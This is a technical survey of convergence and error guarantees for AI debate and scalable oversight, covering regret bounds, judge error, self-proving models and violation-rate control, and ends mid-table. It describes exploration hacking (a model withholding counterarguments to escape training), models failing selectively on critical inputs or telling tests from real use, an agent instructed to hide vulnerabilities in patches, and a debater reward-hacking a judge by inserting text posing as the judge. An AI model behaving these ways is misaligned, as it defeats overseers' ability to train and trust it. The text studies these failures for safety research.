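Hedge must update a weight for every strategy in each round, which is impossible when the strategies are all the messages a debater could write. There are N = 2^1000 possible messages of 1,000 bits. The number of rounds is still manageable, because regret grows only with √(ln N), and ln N is about 693. Ignoring constants, an average regret of 0.01 takes about seven million rounds.

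Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, replace the list of weights with an oracle. A pure oracle receives the opponent's past moves and returns the single message that would have earned the most against those moves. A pure oracle isn't enough, because efficient algorithms that use only this oracle have regret of order √N in the worst case, according to a lower bound by Hazan and Koren that the paper cites.

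A smooth oracle adds a random bonus to every message's total before it picks the best one. The follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm plays whatever this oracle returns. It makes one oracle call per round, and its expected regret is O(√(T ln N)). The random bonuses make the player hard to predict. In the checking game with no reward for truth, a Bob who knows the history could predict each lie that a pure oracle would return and catch it.

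In debate, training a model against a collection of past opponents would serve as the oracle. The theorem counts each oracle call as a single step, although the oracle has to search 2^1000 messages, each with its own random bonus. The theorem gives no guarantee if training a debater against fixed opponents gets stuck on a poor reply.

Chen and colleagues also bound internal regret, which is what a player could have gained by replacing one strategy with another every time it came up. If all players have low internal regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, where no player can gain by deviating, even after learning their assigned move. In the example above, guaranteeing this with a failure probability of 1 per cent would take about 140 million oracle calls per round instead of one. Zero-sum debates don't need this guarantee, because low ordinary regret is enough.

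In their small experiment with noise, GPT-3.5 models debated 100 reading-comprehension questions. Adding noise to the judge's scores and sampling the debaters' replies at random led to more correct verdicts (one-tailed p = 0.045). Nobody trained the debaters, so the result has little bearing on convergence.

Buzaglo and colleagues also assume that each player has a hidden set R of r good strategies, each of which does better than any strategy outside R, whatever the opponent does. They suggest thinking of R as the grammatical sentences. Their algorithm starts with a set of one strategy, adds best replies to it, and learns within that set. They bound swap regret, which measures how much more a player could have earned in hindsight by replacing each strategy with a substitute chosen for that strategy.

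| Algorithm | Regret, ignoring constants | Work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | √(T ln N) | proportional to N |
| Follow-the-perturbed-leader | √(T ln N) | one smooth-oracle call |
| Chen and colleagues | √(T ln N), ordinary and internal | T log(T/δ) oracle calls, plus time polynomial in T |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | √(T ln N) ordinary; √(Tr³ ln r) swap if R exists | polynomial in T |

Here δ is the probability of failure. The swap bound doesn't depend on N, but it is still large. With r = 100, reaching an average swap regret of 0.01 takes around 46 billion rounds.

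The proof of the swap bound also has a gap. As printed, the algorithm adds strategies only during the first log T rounds. Suppose R contains two strategies, and the opponent's play favours strategy 1 in those rounds and strategy 2 afterwards. The algorithm's set then contains only strategy 1, so a learner restricted to that set never plays the better strategy, and its regret grows in proportion to T. The full algorithm also runs follow-the-perturbed-leader over all strategies, which keeps its ordinary regret low, but the swap-regret proof relies on the same faulty step. Letting the algorithm add strategies at any time seems to repair the proof when a hidden set exists.

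For debate, the larger problem is that a hidden set can separate sensible arguments from gibberish but usually can't separate honest arguments from convincing false ones. In the checking game, a lie beats the truth whenever Bob checks the wrong part, so telling the truth isn't better than lying against everything the opponent might do. Lechner and colleagues point out that both papers take the payoffs as fixed and assume that the equilibrium answer is correct, so the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides.

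### How exact training has to be

As the previous section explained, the equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate requires a tolerance below ε/ρ^(d+1) for a target error of ε. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, that is

0.01/256 ≈ 0.00004.

The tolerance is so small because an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/256, and training has to be accurate to within 1 per cent of that.

If the error shrinks as 1/√T, reaching this tolerance takes about 25,600² rounds, or 660 million. Allowing for constant factors, a billion is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, a developer needs about as many debates just to measure such a small difference, because the standard error of the average payoff must fall to 0.00004.

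The general regret bound gives a much larger number of rounds, because each strategy in this theorem is a whole network that can answer every question. If N is the number of possible networks with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln N is about 11 billion, and the bound rises to around 7 × 10^18 rounds. This is an upper limit, and real networks may learn far faster, but a proof would have to include the reason.

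Some protocols need much more precise training than others. The previous section showed that, in the later protocol by Li and colleagues, the share of false answers is at most 2αρ^d at a tolerance of α. With the same ρ and d, keeping this share to 5 per cent requires a tolerance of about 0.0004, ten times looser than for the earlier protocol. At a 1/√T rate, that takes a hundred times fewer rounds, or about seven million.

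The regret theorem also leads to the wrong kind of equilibrium for prover-estimator debate. It covers the average of many Alices against the average of many Bobs, but the debate theorem requires a single Alice and a Bob who replies well to her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against a nearly best reply. They don't say how many updates are enough.

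In the checking game, this advice works if Alice changes slowly. For example, she could use Hedge with η = 0.1 while Bob switches to an exact best reply after each of her steps, checking the part where she is more likely to lie. This keeps her two lies about equally likely, and both become less likely in the long run. If she starts with equal weights, she lies about 1.3 per cent of the time after 200 rounds. If she switched to a best reply as quickly as Bob does, they would return to the four-step cycle. Bob still never learns to toss a coin, so the earlier warning about freezing him applies.

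### When both players climb the same function

Convergence is easier to prove when the players' interests overlap. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an AI agent with a human supervisor. At each step, the agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human either lets it proceed ("trust") or is ready to intervene ("oversee"). The human can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

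The rewards are designed to make the interaction a Markov potential game. Such a game has a single function Φ of both players' strategies, and when one player changes strategy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. A player who improves its own value therefore also increases Φ. A sequence of these improvements can't cycle, because Φ would have to keep rising and still return to its old value. If each player follows the gradient of its own reward, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

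The checking game cannot have such a function. Each of the four moves in its cycle raises the mover's payoff by 2, so Φ would have to rise by 8 on the way back to where it started. The same is true of any real debate. If a zero-sum game had a function Φ, Alice's payoff would be u = Φ + U(b) and Bob's would be −u = Φ + W(a), where U depends only on Bob's strategy and W only on Alice's. Subtracting gives

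2u = U(b) − W(a).

The payoff would be a sum of one term for each player, and Bob's best strategy would not depend on what Alice said.

Overman and Bayati's simplest design gives both players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. They prove that some safe pair of policies minimises the cost of oversight, and that neither player can improve on it by switching to another safe policy. But this game also has a bad equilibrium. With the costs from their first experiment, the shared reward at a single dangerous step is as follows:

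| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the human always trusts, asking only lowers the agent's payoff, and if the agent always plays, overseeing only lowers the human's payoff. "Play" and "trust" are therefore an equilibrium, however large the penalty for unsafe actions. A theorem that training reaches some equilibrium does not rule this one out. But the agent gains from asking if the human oversees more than once in 500 times, so training that starts with frequent asking and overseeing is unlikely to end at this equilibrium.

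In the experiment, an agent crossed a grid on which lava had appeared after its original training. The simulated human could recognise danger but chose randomly among the safe moves. The rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 training steps, while the share of steps with an intervention fell from around 50 per cent to 28 per cent. A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an agent works with tools such as email, and a language model with 30 billion parameters played each role. Average reward on test scenarios levelled off at 8.4, with a standard deviation of 2.1 across ten runs. Neither experiment involved a real human. The convergence theorem assumes that a player can adjust its behaviour in each state separately, which a large network cannot do.

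Real supervisors and agents won't have exactly the same interests. Overman and Bayati allow each one's reward to differ from a shared reward by up to κ. If the agent gains by acting on its own at some step, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With the grid's γ of 0.99 and κ = 0.05, this bound is 20, so a small difference in rewards can allow a large loss.

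### What training never tries

Regret compares a learner's reward with what every strategy it could have played would have received. Hedge calculates that reward for each strategy, and an oracle searches all the strategies. A network in training learns mostly from what it did, so a convergence proof for networks needs an assumption about exploration. The assumption is that whenever another strategy would receive noticeably more reward, training either tries that strategy often enough to reinforce it or reaches it through smaller changes that each increase the reward.

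This assumption can fail without any bad intent. In the prime-counting debate, for example, a Bob who plays randomly almost never reaches the false count, so his reward levels off just as it would at an equilibrium.

A strategic model could cause the same failure on purpose to keep training from changing it. Buhl and colleagues suspected that this is the main danger, and UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls it exploration hacking. A debater might be able to find a counterargument to a false claim but withhold it, and the judge would then accept the claim. This can happen even if every policy with the highest possible reward is safe, because training never reaches those policies. The debater loses reward each time it stays silent, but if it never gives the counterargument, training has no example of the better result to reinforce.

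UK AISI suggests freezing one player and training the other against it. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it had not been holding back. The evidence is weak if both players come from the same model, because the player being trained may hold back as well.

Another suggestion is to estimate what the trained model should be able to discover by drawing many samples from a trusted model and keeping the best one. If the trusted model finds a counterargument once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding it in 1,000 samples. But no number of samples will reveal a counterargument that only the trained model can find.

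## Bounding mistakes when the judge must be learned or can err

The regret theorems in the previous section assume the payoffs are known. A model in training must learn what convinces the judge, and the judge may be wrong. Lechner and colleagues study both problems as online learning, where the aim is to prove a mistake bound, a limit on how many wrong answers a learner gives over any sequence of questions.

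### Learning from verdicts alone

Each round of their model goes as follows:

1. A question arrives whose true answer is 0 or 1.
2. Alice predicts the answer.
3. Alice and Bob take turns choosing arguments from a finite list.
4. The judge gives a verdict, 0 or 1, which depends on the question and the arguments.
5. Both debaters see the verdict, but nobody tells them the true answer.

The debaters know a set of possible judges, and the real judge is one of them. For each possible judge, the true answer to a question is the only verdict that Alice can secure whatever Bob replies. If each debater speaks once, y is the true answer when Alice has some argument p that leads to verdict y for every reply r from Bob. The verdict in a single debate can differ from the true answer even if the judge works as intended, because one of the debaters may have argued badly.

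Alice loses a round if the verdict differs from her prediction, and Bob loses if it agrees. Lechner and colleagues call a round irrefutable if Alice predicts the true answer and argues in a way that secures it. Let L_A and L_B be the numbers of rounds that Alice and Bob lose out of T, and let U be the number of irrefutable rounds. Bob cannot win those, so his regret leaves them out:

R_B = L_B − U.

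If Alice knew the judge, she could win every round, so her regret R_A equals L_A. This differs from the hindsight regret in the previous section.

The number of mistakes M is at most the sum of the two regrets. Alice makes no mistakes in irrefutable rounds, so M is at most T − U. Exactly one debater loses each round, so T = L_A + L_B, and

M ≤ L_A + L_B − U = R_A + R_B.

Suppose that Alice loses 20 of 1,000 rounds and Bob loses the other 980, of which 950 are irrefutable. Alice's regret is 20 and Bob's is 980 − 950 = 30, so Alice has made at most 50 mistakes. A developer could not calculate this bound during training, because counting the irrefutable rounds requires knowing the judge's rule.

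### One question and four possible judges

In the game from the first section, debaters who are optimal by an older standard still make many mistakes. The game has one question, with true answer b, and each debater has two possible arguments, 0 and 1. One of Alice's arguments is conclusive. If she uses the other, the judge repeats Bob's reply.

| | Bob replies 0 | Bob replies 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses the conclusive argument | b | b |
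| Alice uses the other argument | 0 | 1 |

The debaters know neither b nor which argument is conclusive, so there are four possible judges. Alice starts with a random pair of prediction and argument. She keeps it as long as she wins and switches to a random untried pair when she loses. On average, she loses at most 1.5 rounds before she finds the right pair, and no strategy has a better worst case.

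Suppose Bob wants to minimise his worst-case losses. In the worst case, Alice uses the conclusive argument from the start and Bob loses all T rounds whatever he says, so every strategy is equally good by this standard, including always agreeing with Alice. But if Bob always agrees and Alice starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, she wins every round and so never changes her mind. Alice starts with this pair with probability 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. The exact figure is slightly above T/3, because she can also switch to this pair after losing with another one.

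If Bob minimises regret instead, he has to win every round he can, so he always contradicts Alice's prediction. She then loses with every pair except the right one. The theorem bounds the expected number of mistakes at 1.5, and the exact number is 1, because one of the three wrong pairs contains the correct answer.

The example shows that worst-case loss is a poor standard for a theorem. It is less informative about training, because contradicting Alice is never worse for Bob than agreeing with her, and is better whenever she uses the inconclusive argument. Bob would quickly learn to contradict her under any method that rewards him for winning.

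### Opponents and partners

Minimising worst-case regret can also fail. In another example from the same paper, one special question may come up repeatedly among an unlimited supply of ordinary ones. The judge answers the special question correctly whatever the debaters say. The true answer to every ordinary question is 0, but Alice can defend it only if she guesses which of two arguments works, and the right guess varies unpredictably from question to question.

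If all the questions are ordinary and new, Alice loses half of them on average, so her worst-case regret is at least T/2. If she also tosses a coin whenever the special question comes up, ignoring earlier verdicts, her worst-case regret is still T/2, so she counts as optimal. But when every round poses the special question, she makes T/2 mistakes on average, whereas debaters who cooperate to find the truth learn the answer from the first verdict and make at most one mistake.

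Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters as opponents can be worse than training them as partners, and they recommend more work on cooperation. The example supports this only weakly, because an Alice who competes with Bob can also repeat the first verdict, which leaves her worst-case regret at T/2 and reduces her mistakes to at most one. Cooperation is also difficult in practice, because the partners' shared goal is to make few mistakes and a developer cannot reward that directly when nobody sees the true answers.

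For cooperating debaters, the paper shows that the best mistake bound a deterministic strategy can guarantee is exactly d, the debate learning dimension. This dimension is defined using trees of possible runs. At each step of a run, the environment poses a question, the debaters choose a prediction and a complete debate, and the environment chooses a verdict. The verdicts along each path must all be consistent with at least one possible judge. When the path ends, the environment picks, from the judges consistent with those verdicts, the one that makes the most predictions wrong. A tree's depth is the fewest mistakes on any of its paths, and d is the greatest depth of any tree.

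Unlike in ordinary online learning, the learner here never finds out whether its predictions were right, so the optimal algorithm keeps a separate count of past mistakes for every truth that is still possible. It then chooses the prediction and the debate that minimize the worst final count.

In a small example of this dimension, there is one question and 20 arguments. If the true answer is 0, the judge always says 0. If it is 1, exactly one of the arguments is a key, and the judge says 1 whenever either debater uses it. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so trying them all takes ten rounds, and until then either answer may be true. If they predict each answer five times during those ten rounds, they make five mistakes whichever answer is true. This class has dimension d = 5, and in general a dimension of d requires 4d arguments.

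### What corrupted verdicts cost

Suppose that up to k verdicts can be wrong, meaning that the judge's own rule would have given the opposite verdict. In the example with the key, an adversary can flip the first k verdicts that should be 1. The debaters then have to try every argument k + 1 times, which takes 2d(k + 1) rounds, and a deterministic strategy makes at least d(k + 1) mistakes in the worst case. With d = 5, ten corrupted verdicts raise this lower bound from 5 to 55.

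The paper also proves a lower bound of order kd for randomised strategies. The order is correct, but the explicit count in the proof is too high by a factor of up to two, because it does not account for the fact that a long run of zeros makes 0 the more likely answer.

Even a low rate of corruption can cause many mistakes when d is large. With 200 arguments, d is 50. If an adversary may corrupt 1 per cent of verdicts, both answers remain possible for the entire run, and the adversary can make any deterministic strategy wrong at least half the time.

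Ordinary online learning tolerates errors much better. If k of the labels shown to the learner are false, the number of mistakes is at most

k + O(√(kL) + L),

where L, the Littlestone dimension, plays the role of d. Over a long run with 1 per cent of labels false, the learner's error rate approaches 1 per cent. In debate it may stay at a multiple of the corruption rate.

The damage also has an upper limit. For any set of judges with dimension d, cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd if they know k in advance:

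1. They run 4k copies of the optimal algorithm.
2. In each round, they predict the answer that most copies favour.
3. They pick one copy at random. It chooses the arguments, and it alone sees the verdict.

Each corrupted verdict reaches only one copy, so at least 3k copies remain clean. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those are clean. The picked copy is then both clean and wrong with probability at least 1/4. Each clean copy can be wrong at most d times when picked, so this happens at most 4kd times in total. The majority therefore makes at most four times as many mistakes on average, or 16kd.

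Random corruption can be easier to cope with. In a third example, the true answer is the same for all questions, but for each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. Debaters who argue at random get the right verdict 75 per cent of the time. If they predict the answer that most past verdicts gave, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions there are. If a random third of the verdicts are also made wrong, only 2/3 × 3/4, or half, are right. The verdicts then contain no information about the true answer, and the debaters make 1.5 mistakes for every corrupted verdict. At a corruption rate of 10 per cent, 67.5 per cent of verdicts would still be right, and the majority would soon settle on the true answer.

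### How much the constructed examples say about practice

In the example with the key, trying one argument reveals nothing about the other 19. A real judge tends to react similarly to similar arguments, so one verdict is evidence about many others. The adversary in the example also sees what the debaters do and suppresses exactly the verdicts that would settle the question. The lower bound of order kd shows that some judges are this hard to learn, but human judges may not be.

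The upper bound is no easier to apply, because the debaters need a list of possible judges that includes the real one, and the optimal algorithm has to search trees that are far too large. Nobody has estimated d for a human judge.

Two sources suggest that modelling human error as random corruption is too optimistic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

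A consistent bias doesn't count as corruption in this theory. If a judge always accepts a certain bad argument for answer 1, the debaters face a different judge, whose "true" answer is 1. They can learn to predict that judge perfectly, with no mistakes by the paper's measure, and still give people false answers. The rest of this section covers three responses to judge error: replacing the judge with a proven algorithm, limiting how much an argument can depend on wrong judgements, and controlling the rate of harm during use.

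### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to convince a hand-written verifier that has been analysed in advance. The verifier must be sound, meaning that on every input it accepts a false answer with probability at most s. A model is β-self-proving if, on a question drawn from a given distribution, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

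The guarantee β is the model's average success rate over questions, whereas the limit s applies to each question separately. Running the verifier therefore protects a user on the particular question they ask, even if the model is bad or hostile.

Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, the model supplies the numbers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that

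3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A false answer always fails one of the checks, so s is zero.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations in which a prover convinced the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The second method needs no examples, but the model learns nothing until it produces a proof that the verifier accepts. They therefore suggest starting with transcripts.

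If an honest prover that runs in polynomial time exists, it can generate the transcripts. Otherwise, one may be able to generate the proof first and then the question. For example, finding the prime factors of p − 1 for a given large prime p is hard, but one can multiply some primes, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. The model may then learn patterns in how the questions were made, so the questions have to resemble those it will be given in use.

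Their convergence theorem covers only transcript learning. To reach a success rate of 1 − ε in expectation, training needs on the order of

C²N²L²/ε²

transcripts. Here C is the largest number of tokens the prover sends, N limits the size of the parameters, and L limits how fast the model's outputs change with them. Halving the error rate or doubling the length of the proofs therefore quadruples the bound. The theorem has two main conditions:

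- Some setting of the parameters within the size limit already succeeds with probability 1 − ε/2.
- The probability that the model reproduces the transcript is a concave function of its parameters, which rules out misleading local optima.

Neural networks do not satisfy the second condition in general, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge. No model that learns can satisfy it for all parameter values, because a probability that is concave everywhere must be constant. The first condition requires the good parameters to reproduce the particular proofs in the transcripts, because training maximises agreement with them. If the transcripts use a different valid proof each time, no model can agree with them often, even if it can prove every answer. For example, the numbers 30 and 42 have infinitely many suitable pairs, such as 3 and −2 or 10 and −7, so the transcripts should follow a fixed rule for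 choosing one.

In the experiments, a transformer with 6.3 million parameters worked on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A user who insisted on a proof would have rejected more than a third of the answers from a model trained on plain transcripts, and nearly all of the rejected answers would have been correct. Verifier feedback helped, but it took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcripts. The figures for this method differ slightly between the paper's text and its results table. Adding steps of Euclid's algorithm to the transcripts worked best. The models also proved answers for pairs of numbers that need more steps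 than the transcripts showed, so they had learned more than how to carry out those steps.

These are small experiments from 2024. Amit and colleagues report that others have since applied verifier feedback to full-scale language models, and that this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is now widely used. But the training method does not itself provide the soundness guarantee. For example, a program that passes a set of tests may still contain a bug. There is also no convergence theorem for verifier feedback. Each kind of task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model, and nobody can write a sound verifier for some tasks, such as judging whether a research plan is safe.

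### When a model can choose where to fail

Without a sound verifier, most guarantees cover only a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, so they do not resolve UK AISI's worry from the first section that a capable model might choose which inputs it fails on. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies people who review a model's answers and may err. It divides earlier guarantees into those that bound false acceptance for every strategy a prover might use and those that bound only an average error over tasks.

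Suppose that a fraction p of inputs are critical, in the sense that an error on one of them would cause serious harm. If all the errors fall on critical inputs, the error rate on those inputs can be as high as

ε/p,

or 100 per cent if ε is larger than p. With ε = 0.001 and one critical input in 100, the model may fail on 10 per cent of critical inputs. With one in 10,000, it may fail on all of them and still meet its guarantee. To limit failures to 1 per cent on inputs that rare, ε would have to be one in a million.

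If errors fell at random, the same model would fail on only 0.1 per cent of critical inputs, however rare they were. So the two interpretations of the same ε give failure rates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

Testing doesn't close this gap. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, then 10,000 random tests will miss the failure 37 per cent of the time. If the model can tell tests from real use, it may pass any number of tests and still fail in real use.

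A per-input guarantee like that of self-proving models would solve the problem, because a model could then choose only the inputs on which it fails to prove its answer. For other tasks, UK AISI lists several open questions. One is whether methods like online training could work on proposed actions, so that an overseer sees a bad action before the system carries it out. Another is how to restrict what a system can do in the ε error cases. A third is whether a model can decline unsafe questions without undermining the guarantee, since the overseer learns nothing from questions the model declines.

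### Systematic errors by human judges

A similar problem arises if the human judge fails on certain inputs. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. He changes the debate so that Alice can win only if her argument survives any such set of errors.

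Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may also choose a rule that rejects some questions, up to a fraction ε of μ. If the debate would consult the judge on a rejected question, Bob supplies the answer instead. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

In the vote from earlier sections, 66 of 99 studies support a claim. If μ gives the 99 questions equal weight and ε is 10 per cent, Bob can rewrite nine answers, but he needs 17 to overturn the result, so Alice wins. The contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 passages are, so Bob needs to rewrite just one answer. Alice therefore loses even if the contract is fine and ε is only 0.01 per cent. The protocol avoids systematic errors by rejecting arguments that a small share of changed answers could overturn, including honest ones.

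The rule may be far too large to write down. Irving therefore proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question. The protocol queries Cliff to find out whether the rule rejects a question, then resets him to the saved state so that he cannot adapt his answers to the course of the debate. It also queries him on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. With 10,000 samples and a true rejection rate of 1 per cent, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, and none of these checks takes human time. However, Cliff must already have worked out which human answers to reject throughout a large tree, which is difficult. Irving also isn't sure what guarantee remains when the debaters have limited computing power.

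The choice of μ matters more than these details. One candidate is the distribution of questions that people usually face. But trained debaters may steer the judge towards strange questions, and these may all lie within the small fraction on which people are wrong. The other candidate is the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. A developer can observe this distribution, but still has to assume that people are mostly right on it.

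Wei Dai raised a related objection in the comments. If μ is broad, the questions relevant to any one debate are a tiny part of it, and Bob can reject all of them. For example, if the 99 questions about studies were among a million equally likely ones, an ε of 0.01 per cent would let Bob rewrite 100 answers, more than enough to win every time. Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers.

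Irving's reply addressed only the second point. In some cases, a larger team of experts with more time can give better answers, and developers can compare these with the usual answers to get a rough estimate of ε. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this fallback "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how high it can go before progress stops rather than by how often people are wrong.

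The first point is less serious if a guarantee for most debates is enough. Suppose people are wrong on 1 per cent of all the questions that debaters put to them, and every debate is a vote like the one above. A vote can go wrong only if at least 17 of its 99 answers are wrong, so at most 5.8 per cent of votes can go wrong, however the errors are distributed. But this is again an average, and a model that can choose its topic may choose one where the vote goes wrong.

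Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the error model was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed. These mistakes may be fairly random, but manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. An ε that holds for rested and unmanipulated judges may not hold for judges a debater is trying to mislead.

### Controlling the rate of violations during use

The last approach measures harm during deployment and adjusts how cautiously the system acts, rather than trying to make the model or the judge reliable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on conformal methods, statistical techniques that give guarantees without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

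At each step, an agent proposes several actions and assigns each a utility U. One of the options is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score all the options. The penalty Δ for an action is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system takes the action with the highest

U − λΔ,

where λ sets the level of caution. After the step, it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a safety violation, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α). Here α is the target rate of violations and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe steps cancel one violation.

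The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Suppose that above some level λ̄ the penalty always outweighs the utility, so the system chooses the default and causes no loss. Then λ can never rise above λ̄ + η. Since each violation pushes λ up, a limit on λ also limits the number of violations. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss after n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. If λ̄ = 3 and λ₀ = 0, the extra term is 31/n, so the bound is 36 per cent after 100 steps and 6 per cent after 3,100.

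Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the experimenters told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, all instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

| Method | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved |
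|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets mostly because of the feedback about which deployed patches were vulnerable, and the overseers added little. A system with no overseers could deploy the most thorough patch for one issue in 11, chosen at random, and the low-effort patch for the others. It would also deploy vulnerable patches 5 per cent of the time, and it would solve about 13.5 per cent of issues. The ten overseers raised the share of issues solved by less than one percentage point, or two to three issues out of 300.

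The overseers may have helped more in a second test, on text-based games with ethical choices. With a target of 15 per cent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent in one game, and the reward did not drop.

Real feedback is less reliable than in these tests. Overman and Bayati show that zero-mean noise adds only a term that shrinks as 1/√n, and that a delay of up to D steps adds D/n. The effect of systematic errors doesn't shrink. If reviewers notice only half of all violations, the true violation rate can settle at twice the target. If the agent learns to cause harm that reviewers never notice, λ falls and the system becomes less cautious.

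The guarantee also limits how often violations happen, but not how bad they are. If λ in the example above cannot fall below zero, as in the software test, it will be at zero after a long period of good behaviour. An agent could then commit 32 violations in a row before the system switched to the default. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should accompany monitoring of individual actions.

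## Checking the assumptions in training experiments

Overman and Bayati could show that their method met its targets because they knew which patches were vulnerable. Experimenters can similarly test several assumptions of the convergence proofs by training debaters on tasks whose answers the experimenters know but withhold from the judge. They can then measure how far the players are from equilibrium, the prover's payoff, how strongly arguments depend on their parts, and whether the judge stays accurate.

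### Training a fresh opponent against a frozen model

A developer can find a lower bound on exploitability, the players' total gain from best replies, although nobody can calculate the exact value for large networks. The developer freezes the original Alice and trains a new Bob against her, then freezes the original Bob and trains a new Alice against him. Suppose the original Alice wins 60 per cent of debates against the original Bob and 45 per cent against the new Bob, while the new Alice wins 68 per cent against the original Bob. Exploitability is then at least 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. A gain this large means that the original players have weaknesses their training opponents did not exploit, so training has not reached an equilibrium.

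A small gain is harder to interpret, because the new opponent may miss a winning reply for the same reason the old one did. It helps to use a larger model, or one from a different family, as the new opponent. Small gains also take many debates to detect. When win rates are close to 50 per cent, a gain of one percentage point reaches two standard errors only with about 20,000 debates per pairing.

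Sampling is a substitute that needs no training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group, sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model judged the exchanges, so the researchers could identify the critique that did Alice the most damage. This takes about 52,500 model calls and costs around $500 per question. Sampling finds the best reply among those the current Bob is likely to write, but not a reply he would have to learn to write.

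### Judge accuracy under training pressure

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success in making a judge more accurate by training the debaters, after earlier attempts had produced no significant gain. The experiment used reading-comprehension questions. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters in experiments of this kind have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment could not show whether a model that chooses its own answer learns to choose the correct one.

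In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let Alice choose which answer to defend. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. Each debater's reward is their share of the votes, so if six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One network plays both roles. In the baseline, the judge sees only Alice's solution. A further run rewarded Alice for matching the known answers, which gives a rough ceiling on performance.

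They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Accuracy alone can hide a failing judge. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 72 of those and 23 of the 25 false ones is right 74 per cent of the time, as is a judge who accepts 60 of the correct ones and 11 of the false ones. The first judge's coefficient is 0.08 and the second's is 0.34.

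In the baseline, the judge's coefficient fell steadily, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy declined. She learned to insert comments posing as the judge or Bob. She did this about 90 per cent of the time by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost always by 60 per cent. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

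| Training | Alice's peak accuracy on validation problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without debate | 72.6% | declines |
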